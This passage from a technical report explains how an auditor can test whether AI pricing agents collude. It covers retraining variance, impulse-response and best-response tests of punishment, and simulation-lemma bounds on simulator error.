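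Retraining a Q-learning seller should be easy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published their code and seeds, so other researchers should be able to rebuild any of their 1,024 pairs. Retraining a neural network on graphics chips is harder, because a seed doesn't control the rounding errors described earlier. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources of variation one by one, while earlier work had measured only the combined effect of changing the seed.

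Retraining the agent may also require the original learning program, because another version of the same algorithm can produce different results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five versions of one standard algorithm, PPO, on 56 video games. Three versions played at a superhuman level in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15 percent, mostly because of small differences in the code. In a pilot study of another algorithm, one software library began to reduce exploration immediately and another began much later. Hundal and colleagues also repeated a published experiment with a different version of its algorithm, which reversed two of the three conclusions they checked. If the firm's own code is gone, an auditor who downloads a public version of the same algorithm is testing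 a different design.

Training data can matter more than the seed. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), researchers training an agent to operate a computer combined three independent batches of data with eight seeds, and the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the results. They also tried drawing samples from a single batch instead of collecting new ones. On the hardest task, this halved the measured spread from 0.36 to 0.18. It also hid the worst failures, since none of 24 runs scored below 0.10, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independent data. If the vendor trains each customer's agent on fresh data, an auditor who reuses one saved dataset and changes only the seed could likewise underestimate the spread and miss the worst failures.

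When several agents learn together, they can also settle into different stable outcomes. In Stag Hunt, two hunters earn most if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, and hunting hares is safe. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hares. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started a pair of learners from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of initial policies. With an ordinary learning rule, 27 percent of the starting points led to both hunting stag. With a rule that accounts for how the other player will learn, 42.6 percent did. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating earns a player more in any single round, the ordinary rule led to cooperation 8 percent of the time, and rules that account for the other player's learning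 did so 32 to 37 percent of the time.

These percentages are shares of a particular set of starting points, so an auditor who draws the initial weights from a different range than the developer did can get different percentages, even if she copies the learning rule exactly.

Eschenbaum and colleagues examined two pairs of sellers that were trained identically except for the random seed and settled at the same high price. One pair would return to that price after any disturbance, while the other could end up at any of several resting points, depending on the disturbance. A retrained pair that reproduces the recorded price therefore may not have the original pair's strategy.

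### Replication in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers learned early that a few runs can be badly misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated runner ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' averages. A standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, normally strong evidence that the two groups came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, so this one example doesn't establish how often such a difference appears. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

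In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticized most published comparisons for still giving only average or median scores and ignoring the uncertainty from a limited number of training runs. They linked the small number of runs to a shift toward tests that need a lot of computing.

Research on several agents learning together, the kind closest to an auditor's problem, was no better. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers and found no proper measure of uncertainty in a third of them. Papers reported very different scores for the most popular algorithm on the same map of the game StarCraft. Some of these differences remained among papers that matched on every detail they reported, including the game's version and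 the length of training. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) added 29 papers from later in 2022. The share that gave any measure of spread was 31 percent, slightly below the earlier 33.8 percent.

A paper that reports its uncertainty may still omit how much individual agents differ, which an auditor needs to know. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) points out that researchers often report the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks toward zero as runs accumulate even though the differences between agents don't. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, 100 times each. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were consistent with a bell curve, and the others were mostly lopsided or had two peaks. In one task, 30 percent of runs failed completely, but the usual summary,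 the average plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't include those failures in its range. The paper recommends reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

An average can be misleading when scores have two peaks. On the computer-operating agent's hardest task, about 40 percent of runs scored near 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80, so the average of roughly 0.5 was not close to the score of any run.

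Results for agents built on language models are mixed. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training runs of an agent that develops machine-learning software, with success rates of 46.8, 48.0 and 48.8 percent. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, which probably kept the rates close together. *Why2Speak* (2026) also reports three training runs per method, but tracks a measure of behavior it calls the dependence gap. With one method, the three gaps were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each was statistically significant by itself, so a researcher who trained only the second agent could have confidently reported the opposite of what the other two suggest. The tasks in the two papers are too different for a direct comparison, but an auditor shouldn't assume that agents with equal success rates behave alike.

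### One design, 1,024 pairs

The 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained had a mean collusion index of 0.668 and a standard deviation of 0.184. Suppose an auditor retrains the same design and wants to know its mean index to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. She needs

(1.96 × 0.184 / 0.05)² ≈ 52.02

or 53 runs after rounding up. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95 percent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With all 1,024 runs, the margin falls to about 0.01.

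The deployed pair is a single draw from this population. If the results followed a bell curve, one pair in twenty would land more than 1.96 × 0.184 ≈ 0.36 from the mean, however many runs the auditor used to calculate the mean. At 0.36 below the mean, the index is about 0.31 and the average price is 1.61, compared with 1.775 at the mean. At 0.36 above, the index is 1.03, which corresponds to a price slightly above the monopoly price, so a bell curve is probably a poor fit at the top. The auditor should report the observed percentiles instead.

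The deployed pair may not be a random draw. Investigations usually start because prices were high, so an unusually collusive pair is more likely to be audited than a typical one. The vendor may also have trained several agents and sold the most profitable. If it trained ten pairs of this design and kept the one with the highest prices, that pair's expected index would be about 0.95, assuming a bell curve. The auditor would then have to repeat the selection as well as the training, by retraining in groups of ten and keeping the pair with the highest prices from each.

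Fifty-three runs are also too few to rule out rare behavior. If none of the 53 retrained pairs retaliates against a price cut, up to about 6 percent of the pairs this design produces might still retaliate. A vendor with a thousand customers could have dozens of such sellers in use.

### Small changes to the design

All these figures are for an auditor who has copied the design exactly. The earlier result on longer price menus comes from an experiment in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs on each of four menus, always for 2 million rounds. The lowest and highest prices were the same in every menu.

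| Prices on the menu | Mean collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

The likely reason is that a longer menu leaves the sellers with less experience of each situation. With 15 prices, a seller's table has 3,375 cells, so 2 million rounds update each cell almost 600 times on average. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million cells, and 2 million rounds that update one cell each leave at least three quarters of them at their starting values. The experiment can't separate the effect of the menu from the effect of too little training. Longer training might have raised the index for the long menus, so an auditor needs to know which prices the agent could choose and how long the firm trained it.

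The spread between pairs also changed, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for 15 prices but less than 0.003 for 100 or 200. An auditor who mistakenly used 200 prices would find that every retrained pair agreed on a low index. She would probably take this as solid evidence about the firm's design, but it would only show how consistently a different design behaves.

Even the 15-price results don't quite match. The main population had the same menu and the same number of rounds, but its mean was 0.668 and its standard deviation 0.184. A gap of 0.03 between the means of two groups of 1,024 pairs would very rarely arise by chance, so something else in the training or the measurement presumably differed.

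A firm that chooses the test conditions can influence the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of StarCraft algorithms in which one clearly beat another over 14 maps. When they kept only six of the maps, a normal number for such papers, the difference in performance disappeared. A firm that submits its own retraining results could select market conditions in the same way, so the auditor should set them before training begins.

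A regulator might want to know the effect of a single feature, such as whether sellers would still collude if they couldn't see each other's prices. One way to test this is to train some pairs of sellers with the feature and some without. Giving both groups the same seeds can make the estimate far more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households whose government learns its tax policy, with and without a basic income. With the same 22 seeds used for both versions, the estimated change in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was between −0.052 and −0.027. When Sharma analyzed the same runs as if they were unrelated, the range was −0.097 to 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality fell.

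Sharma suggests that learning leads to one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which. If so, comparing runs with the same seed removes most of the variation due to differences between regimes. This doesn't make the comparison more precise if results for the same seed are unrelated, and it can make it less precise if they tend to go in opposite directions. Each agent also needs its own random sequence, as in the simulated stock market described earlier.

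### Retraining one seller against the other

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposed using retraining differently, to test whether a particular pair of sellers is colluding. Two Q-learning sellers train together until their policies settle. The auditor then freezes one and resets the other's exploration, so that it prices at random at first and gradually less so, and lets it learn until its policy settles again. If the retrained seller earns more against its frozen partner than it did before, Courthoud takes this as evidence that the two were colluding.

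High prices may survive partly because both sellers stop experimenting at about the same time. By then each tries only an occasional single price cut, which is unprofitable. A seller that starts experimenting again while its rival's strategy stays fixed may find that a longer series of cuts is profitable. If the rival charges the Nash price in every round, the seller can't find anything better, because the Nash price is already the best reply.

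Courthoud tested retraining from scratch in a preliminary paper, using 100 simulations of a five-price version of the standard market. Retrained sellers earned more than before, including those that could see only their own past price. When the rival was fixed at the Nash price, the retrained seller kept its competitive price and earned no more than before.

The test assumes that when two sellers collude, at least one could earn more against the other by pricing differently. This is a safe assumption for sellers of this type, since it held in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. But two sellers whose threats deterred every profitable price cut would pass the test, even though their collusion is the most stable kind. A different problem would arise if the rival responded to any deviation with permanent competition. The retrained seller's first random price would trigger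 that response, and the seller would end up earning less than before.

False alarms are a bigger worry. A badly trained rival might charge the monopoly price whatever happens. It punishes nobody, yet a retrained seller can profit by undercutting it. Courthoud's only competitive example was an ideal rival that always charges exactly the Nash price. A retrained seller could probably also raise its profits against real sellers that compete imperfectly. If retraining raises profits for nearly every pair, colluding or not, then Harrington's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the test gives almost no evidence of collusion. An auditor should therefore also run the test on pairs that learned to compete, and compare how often profits rise and by how much.

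A positive result isn't evidence of retaliation either. The sellers that saw only their own prices couldn't react to a rival's cut. When one of them was forced to cut its price, it then lowered the price further for a while and lost profit. Courthoud calls this self-punishment and counts it as collusion. Whether or not it is collusion, an auditor who wants to know if an agent retaliated needs to watch the rival's response.

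Courthoud's sellers took between 500,000 and 1.5 million rounds to settle. In a live market with 15-minute rounds, that would take 14 to 43 years, and for much of that time the retrained seller would charge bad prices while every competitor kept its software unchanged. Courthoud rejects live retraining as infeasible for these reasons. An auditor with saved copies of both sellers can run the test on a computer instead. The computing is easier than obtaining the rival's actual policy and a simulator that gives the right profits. She should also retrain the seller with many seeds, since a single attempt may find nothing only because the seller learned badly.

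Courthoud offers a version that uses one firm's records, for cases where the rival's software is unavailable. For each combination of recent prices and the firm's next price, the auditor looks up the latest recorded profit and what happened afterwards. She uses these to calculate which policy would have been best and checks whether it differs from the firm's. The results were noisier. Ordinary sellers switched to more competitive prices, but their profits didn't rise significantly, possibly because the new policy fitted chance patterns in the data. The method again found no better policy against the rival fixed at the Nash price.

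This version depends on the firm having experimented recently. With five prices and a memory of one round, there are 125 combinations to fill in. A seller that still tries random prices may cover most of them, but one that charges 1.775 all year against an equally steady rival covers only one. Older records from when the seller was still exploring would fill in more, but the rival may have followed a different policy then.

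### From a design to a deployed agent

Suppose a vendor's program set prices for two sellers, both copies are lost, and the record shows a constant price of 1.775. The auditor obtains the vendor's training recipe and uses it to train 200 new pairs. Forty of them settle at 1.775, and in 32 of those 40, one seller retaliates when the auditor forces the other to cut its price. She can report that about 80 percent of pairs with this design and price retaliate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. She should also give the results for all 200 pairs, including the range of prices, and state which parts of the recipe she had to guess.

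This result may be enough for a regulator who wants the vendor to change its program. In a case against the two sellers, the 80 percent is only a starting estimate of how likely their lost agents were to retaliate, because eight of the 40 matching pairs didn't retaliate and the record can't show whether the sellers' agents were like those eight or like the other 32.

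## Inferring a strategy from simulated responses

The auditor in the last example classed a pair of sellers as retaliating if one lowered its price after she forced the other to do so. Most economists who study pricing agents use some version of this test, but they disagree about what it proves. Suppose she recovers both original agents and her rerun reproduces the field prices exactly. She still has to find out why neither seller undercuts the other. Undercutting may bring retaliation that costs more than it earns, or it may be profitable and neither seller has discovered this. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call it genuine collusion when retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious collusion when the sellers are missing a chance to earn more.

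### What counts as punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take their definition of punishment from two economists, James Friedman and Dilip Abreu. Friedman's version, from 1971, is the simplest. Each seller charges the high price until anyone departs from it, and then charges the Nash price forever. In the standard pricing experiment, a seller that undercuts a rival at 1.775 by charging 1.60 gains about 0.031 in that round. From the next round on it earns the Nash profit of 0.223 instead of 0.322, a loss of 0.099 per round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses add up to

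0.099 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 1.88

which is about 60 times the gain. Abreu's more general version allows the punishment to end. A seller that fails to carry out its part of the punishment sets off a new one, so punishing is in its own interest too.

Both versions prescribe a path of prices and a response that makes any departure from that path unprofitable. An auditor who only wants to know whether an agent retaliated can stop once she finds the response. To call the pair collusive in Friedman and Abreu's sense, she also has to show that no departure would have been profitable.

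### The impulse-response test

Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of sellers had settled, then forced one of them to undercut for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round against the rival's current price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the forced seller returned to its own in the next round. On average, the rival cut its price at once, and both sellers then climbed back to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small.

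Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment for several reasons. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and it lowered the forced seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering. They argued that a system merely drifting back to rest would not do that. High prices also largely disappeared when collusion would not have been rational. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the profit-based collusion index fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent.

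In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues used the same test to separate genuine from spurious collusion. They gave some sellers unrealistically high starting estimates of every price's value and no random exploration. When a price earns less than estimated, such a seller lowers its estimate and moves on to another price, until its estimates match its profits. These sellers ended up charging high prices even without memory, and they did not punish a forced price cut. Sellers that explored at random priced competitively without memory, and punished cuts when they had memory and a high discount factor.

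### What else triggers the response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 trained pairs with learning turned off and found the same pattern. After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their old price or cycle of prices, after an average of 4.7 rounds. These counts address a reasonable objection to the original evidence, which was mostly averages and could have hidden many pairs that behaved differently.

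They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. A higher price sends customers to the rival, so the rival has nothing to retaliate against. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price to about 1.51, and both sellers then returned to their earlier prices, as before. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found that price rises set off price wars. They also found that some sellers settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them.

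This doesn't rule out punishment. Calvano and colleagues replied that Friedman's strategy also punishes price rises, because it responds to any departure from the agreed price. They admitted that it was puzzling for sellers to learn such a rule by trial and error. But if the rival reacts the same way to a price cut and a price rise, the auditor has evidence that it responds to disturbances, but not that it singles out undercutting.

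### Opponents that really do punish

A seller that understood punishment ought to behave differently towards an opponent that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore paired each of their 2,048 sellers with a scripted opponent that followed Friedman's strategy, and started both at a cooperative price so that punishment wasn't already under way. Within four rounds, 1,577 sellers (77 percent) had undercut the opponent. In each of these pairs, the opponent switched permanently to the Nash price and the two never cooperated again.

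The result mostly concerns how sellers respond to being punished, and a seller could punish others without having learned to avoid punishment itself. The scripted opponent was also unfamiliar to the sellers. Frozen sellers do badly with unfamiliar opponents of every kind, as shown when the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 after rematching, so some of the undercutting may have the same cause.

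Another of their tests compared each seller's reaction to its rival's last price with the reaction that would earn the most in a single round. The average rank correlation was only 0.18, and individual sellers' correlations ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. A low correlation is weak evidence against punishment, because a punishing seller, such as one using Friedman's strategy, isn't trying to earn the most in a single round and would also do poorly on this comparison. The scattered results do suggest that most of a seller's table follows no consistent rule.

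### Why prices return

When two frozen sellers remember only one round, last round's two prices determine this round's. Each of the 225 possible combinations of prices therefore leads to exactly one next combination, and any starting point eventually leads to a repeating cycle or a constant pair of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed all 225 starting points for every pair of sellers. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 percent), every starting point led to the same final prices, so these sellers would return to those prices after any price change an experimenter forced on them.

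For comparison, 1,024 pairs of sellers with random tables, which had learned nothing, were put through the forced cut. They returned to their earlier prices in 70.4 percent of trials, against 99.2 percent for trained pairs. A random pair has 3.4 separate destinations on average, but the largest attracts over three quarters of the starting points, so one forced price usually doesn't move the pair away from it. With random sellers as the comparison group, Harrington's likelihood ratio for the return is only 0.992 / 0.704 ≈ 1.4. Trained pairs did return faster, in about 5 rounds against 14 for random ones.

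Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal test. It shows that the return of prices is poor evidence of punishment, but it isn't evidence against punishment, because a forgiving punishment strategy would also bring prices back from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same result in 2020, with 92 percent of their sessions reaching the long-run prices from every starting point. They took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

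The drop below a small forced cut can also be read in two ways. Calvano and colleagues had in mind a system that returns smoothly to rest. But a Q-learning seller does not represent one price as higher than another, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out, so its return can easily begin with a jump downward.

The forgiving and unforgiving rules that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote by hand also serve as a control for table size. Both fit in the same 225-row table that the trained sellers use, so the sellers could have learned such a rule, and the absence of a punishment strategy is informative. The unforgiving rule punishes forever with a memory of only one round, because a seller following it treats its own low price in the last round as a sign that punishment is under way.

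### The most profitable departure

None of these controls shows whether undercutting would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first calculated this for the usual one-round cut. On average, the forced seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost a discounted 0.208 in later rounds, a net loss of 0.173. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 percent), close to the original finding.

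However, that calculation depends on what the forced seller does next, and the test returns control to the seller's own learned policy, which may choose badly in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a seller at 1.775 is forced to cut to 1.60, and its partner drops to 1.74 and would stay there as long as the seller stayed at 1.60. The seller could earn 0.338 per round indefinitely, 5 percent more than before. But its own policy then drops its price to 1.47, the partner follows, and both take several rounds to return to their earlier prices. The test records a loss and the partner appears to have punished the cut, even though the forced seller's own policy caused most of the loss.

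To avoid this problem, the researchers calculated the best response to each seller's frozen policy by dynamic programming, a method for finding the best plan by working out the value of every situation. The partner's price in each of the 225 situations is known, so the value V of a situation to the seller is

V(situation) = the highest value, over all 15 prices, of (profit this round + 0.95 × V(next situation))

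where the next situation consists of the price just chosen and the partner's price. One standard way to solve this is to set every V to zero and recompute all of them repeatedly. Each pass removes at least 5 percent of the remaining error, so 200 passes leave less than 0.004 percent of it. The result takes account of every possible plan, including cutting for ten rounds, cutting and staying down, or alternating between two prices. The auditor then works out the value of the seller's actual policy in the same way, without the choice of price, and compares the two.

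The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by 93.7 percent for one seller. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers' prices stay high because neither seller ever tries the deviations that would raise its profit.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found both sellers playing a best response in about half of their sessions, with an average shortfall of 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier figure covers only a change of price in one round, after which the seller returns to its own policy, checked at the prices the sellers actually charge. Calvano and colleagues say they solved a system of linear equations, which supports this reading, because the equations would be nonlinear if the seller could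 choose its best price in every later round. Even when no one-round change is profitable, a longer plan can be, as in the example above.

Part of the gap comes from how the pairs were trained. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed 2 million rounds, with regular restarts from random prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain reliably, but the one-round cut again lost money in all five.

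The two groups largely agree about what the sellers do, but disagree about which departures a punishment has to deter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the rival's reaction discourages simple price cuts. That may matter a good deal in a real market, where a competitor who tries lower prices for a day and sees profits fall may well give up. But it doesn't meet Friedman and Abreu's definition, because the high price survives only as long as nobody looks for a better plan. Calvano and colleagues' best remaining evidence is that prices fell when they lowered the discount factor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained only at 0.95, so their results don't explain this. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the discount factor also changes how quickly a Q-learning seller replaces old experience with new, so the threat of future losses isn't the only possible cause.

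### A pair that passes the test without colluding

In a market with only two prices, high and low, a researcher can check every strategy. Each seller then has 16 possible policies, which makes 256 pairs, whereas with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, used the smaller market to build a pair that produces the expected response to a forced cut although its strategies are not in equilibrium:

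| Prices in the last round | Seller A now charges | Seller B now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A gains 0.030 in the first round and loses 0.115 in the second, so the cut lowers its total profit. This looks just like punishment, but if B cuts its price, A keeps charging the high price. B could therefore undercut A in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338, or 9 percent more. An auditor would discover this by forcing each seller to cut in turn. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price cuts and rises, because a one-round cut gives little evidence of how a seller would respond to a rival that kept its price low.

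They then trained 1,000 pairs in the two-price market. In 41 percent, both sellers learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one round, which punishes the cut, and then return to the high price. With a high enough discount factor, neither seller can gain by departing from this strategy. Another 2.4 percent learned Friedman's strategy. In about 53 percent, the two policies weren't best responses to each other. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices didn't come from a collusive equilibrium.

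The June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that Q-learning sellers reach collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. The simulated firms also start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which the paper argues points to an explicit agreement. For an auditor, these arguments bear more on how two agents came to collude than on whether two finished agents are colluding.

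High prices can also arise when the sellers' strategies cannot punish a rival. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe "spontaneous coupling", a statistical link between two sellers' estimates of the value of their actions as they learn together. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between sellers without memory, this link can keep both switching between cooperating and defecting. While both defect, they earn little and lower their estimates of defecting, until cooperating looks better to both at about the same time. The link depends on each seller updating only its estimate for the action it just took, and it disappears if the sellers explore enough.

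When an auditor reruns two sellers with learning on, each seller's learning affects the other's. After a forced price cut, prices might fall and then recover because both sellers are revising their estimates, with no threat involved. She should repeat the test with learning off. If a seller without memory then keeps its price unchanged, its earlier response came from learning.

Researchers have nevertheless found Q-learning sellers that do punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which such sellers settle on high prices with no punishment, and others under which they settle on Friedman's strategy. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough that the learned strategies can be read directly, and the most successful sellers played win-stay, lose-shift. The seller in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also learned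 to punish a departure for exactly one round. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), sellers with four prices appeared to punish under some rules for when prices could change but not under others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied one market, with one demand formula and 15 prices, so their result doesn't establish how Q-learning sellers behave in general, and an auditor has to test the particular pair she is auditing.

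### Neural networks and language models

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests a more modern kind of seller in the standard market. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose one, and it can charge any price in a range. In 36 percent of the simulations, the rival's response made a one-round departure unprofitable. In the rest, the profitable departures typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The paper concludes that the high prices in that 36 percent are best responses to each other. Inferring this from one-round departures seems unsafe given the results for Q-learning sellers. For them, a one-round price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but a longer plan was nearly always profitable.

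Many of the controls work for any agent that an auditor can run. She can force a price up as well as down, pair the agent with scripted opponents, and rematch it with strangers. If prices are continuous, there are infinitely many starting points, so she can't follow each one to its end. If the agents still remember only one round, she can approximate the calculation with a fine grid of prices. With 200 prices for each seller, there are 40,000 situations, which a computer can easily check. For an agent with a long memory, she can train a new seller to exploit the frozen agent, as in Courthoud's test.

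Random policies may be a poor comparison group. A neural network with random weights may give almost the same price whatever its inputs, so its prices would return to their earlier level after nearly every disturbance. Agents of the same design that learned to compete would be a better comparison group, and would also let the auditor calculate the likelihood ratio that Harrington had in mind.

With a language-model agent, the auditor should resample from the same history with the rival's last price lowered, raised or left unchanged. If the agent cuts its own price in 70 percent of continuations after a rival's cut, 65 percent after a rise and 20 percent after no change, it is reacting to any unexpected change in the rival's price. If the corresponding figures are 70, 15 and 20 percent, it is reacting to undercutting.

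She can't calculate a best response to such an agent, but she can list plans, such as cutting the price for one round, for ten, or for good, and run each of them many times. The most profitable plan in a noisy experiment will look better than it is, because luck helped it rank first, so she should measure its profit again in new runs. To check that the agent is able to punish, she can instruct a copy to match every price cut. If the copy can't do this, the original's failure to punish is weak evidence about its strategy.

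### The order of the probes

The table starts with the probes that need the fewest resources, and some results make the later probes unnecessary. The auditor should apply each probe to both sellers.

| Probe | Result | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rival's past prices in the agent's input | The agent's price never changes | The agent ignores its rival and cannot be punishing it |
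| | The price changes | The agent reacts to its rival |
| Force a one-round price cut | The rival does not lower its price | No retaliation against this cut |
| | The rival lowers its price and the cut loses money | Retaliation that makes a brief cut unprofitable |
| Force a one-round price rise | The rival responds as it did to the cut | A response to any disturbance, which may or may not be punishment |
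| | The rival does not lower its price | A response aimed at undercutting |
| Force longer and permanent cuts | The rival gives up while the cut continues | Retaliation that a patient competitor could outlast |
| | The rival stays low until the cut ends | Retaliation that lasts as long as the undercutting |
| Start from many other prices, and compare with random or competitive agents | Prices return about as often in both groups | The return of prices is not evidence of punishment |
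| Calculate or search for the best response | A plan raises profit substantially | High prices that survive because nobody tries that plan |
| | An exact calculation finds no profitable plan | Together with retaliation, collusion in Friedman and Abreu's sense |
| | An incomplete search finds no profitable plan | No profitable departure among the plans tried |
| Use scripted opponents and rematching | The response disappears with other rivals | Behavior that belongs to this pair |

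For a typical pair from the standard experiment, the auditor could report that each seller retaliates against a brief price cut and that the cut loses money. She would have to add that the sellers respond to a price rise in the same way, and that a better plan would have raised one seller's profit by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. This evidence supports a finding that the agents retaliated, but not that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

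## Measuring how far the simulator departs from the field

In the standard pricing experiment, the demand formula defines the whole market, so the simulated customers don't have to resemble real ones. An auditor investigating two real sellers has to reconstruct their customers' behavior from a year of sales, and also model delivery times, stock shortages and anything else the agents respond to. She will get some of this slightly wrong, and small errors can add up over a long simulation.

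### The simulation lemma

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far they can add up. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, give a version that also works for agents with long memories. Suppose an agent runs for H steps and ends with a score between 0 and R. At each step, the history so far and the agent's action determine the odds of what happens next. The one-step error, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the field and in the simulator. If a customer buys with probability 0.30 in the field and 0.31 in the simulator, and nothing else differs, ε is 0.01. The lemma states that

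|expected score in the field − expected score in the simulator| ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

where ε₁ is the error at the first step, ε₂ the error at the second, and so on, each averaged over the situations the agent reaches in the field.

The proof compares a run in the field with a run in the simulator from the same starting point. As long as their histories match, the agent sees the same things in both and takes the same action. With the random draws matched as closely as possible, the histories diverge at each step with probability ε, so the chance that they diverge at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If they do diverge, then in the worst case one run ends with the maximum score and the other with zero.

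With an error of 0.01 per step, the gap between the two scores is at most 20 percent of the maximum score after 20 steps. After 100 steps the limit is 100 percent, which is uninformative because two scores can never differ by more than that.

The score can also measure things other than money. If the auditor scores a run 1 when the agent retaliates and 0 when it doesn't, the lemma applies to the probability of retaliation. If an agent retaliates in 62 percent of 20-step simulations with that error, its true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percent.

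Adding up the error from each step overstates the possible gap between simulator and field in long runs, because it counts further errors in histories that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two sets of probabilities still overlap. If the error is at most 0.01 in every situation, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, still overlaps after 100 steps. The gap is therefore at most about 63 percent of the maximum, compared with 100 percent under the sum.

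They also prove the tightest possible limit on the error in discounted scores, which economists use for pricing agents. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 0.01 per round and exact profits, a seller's discounted profit can be off by up to 16 percent of its maximum. A forced price cut in the standard experiment cost the seller only 3 to 4 percent, so this guarantee is too weak to confirm that a cut loses money. Lowering the limit to 3 percent would require an error below about 0.002 per round.

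These are worst cases, and a simulator may do much better because many errors cancel out or don't affect the score. The auditor also rarely knows ε. For agents that read text, ε is close to 1 at almost every step, since a simulated person hardly ever words a message exactly as the real one would. She can treat messages with the same meaning as the same event, but only if she assumes that the agent does too. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the errors in their own simulator and say that the lemma gives no numerical guarantee for its scores. In practice, the lemma is useful as a reason to keep reruns short and to make the simulator accurate in the situations the agent reaches.

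### Bias, estimation error and coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the data used to build a simulator include the situations the agent reaches in the rerun. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that separates two sources of error: the simulator's mistakes on the data used to build it, and the difference between the policy being tested and the policy that produced those data. An auditor who reruns the deployed agent unchanged should have little error from the second source, because the same agent produced her data.

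She loses this advantage when she forces a price cut that never happened. The lemma then compares the simulator with a market in which the cut did happen, which she has no record of. A simulator can reproduce the whole year almost perfectly and still be badly wrong from the first round after the cut.

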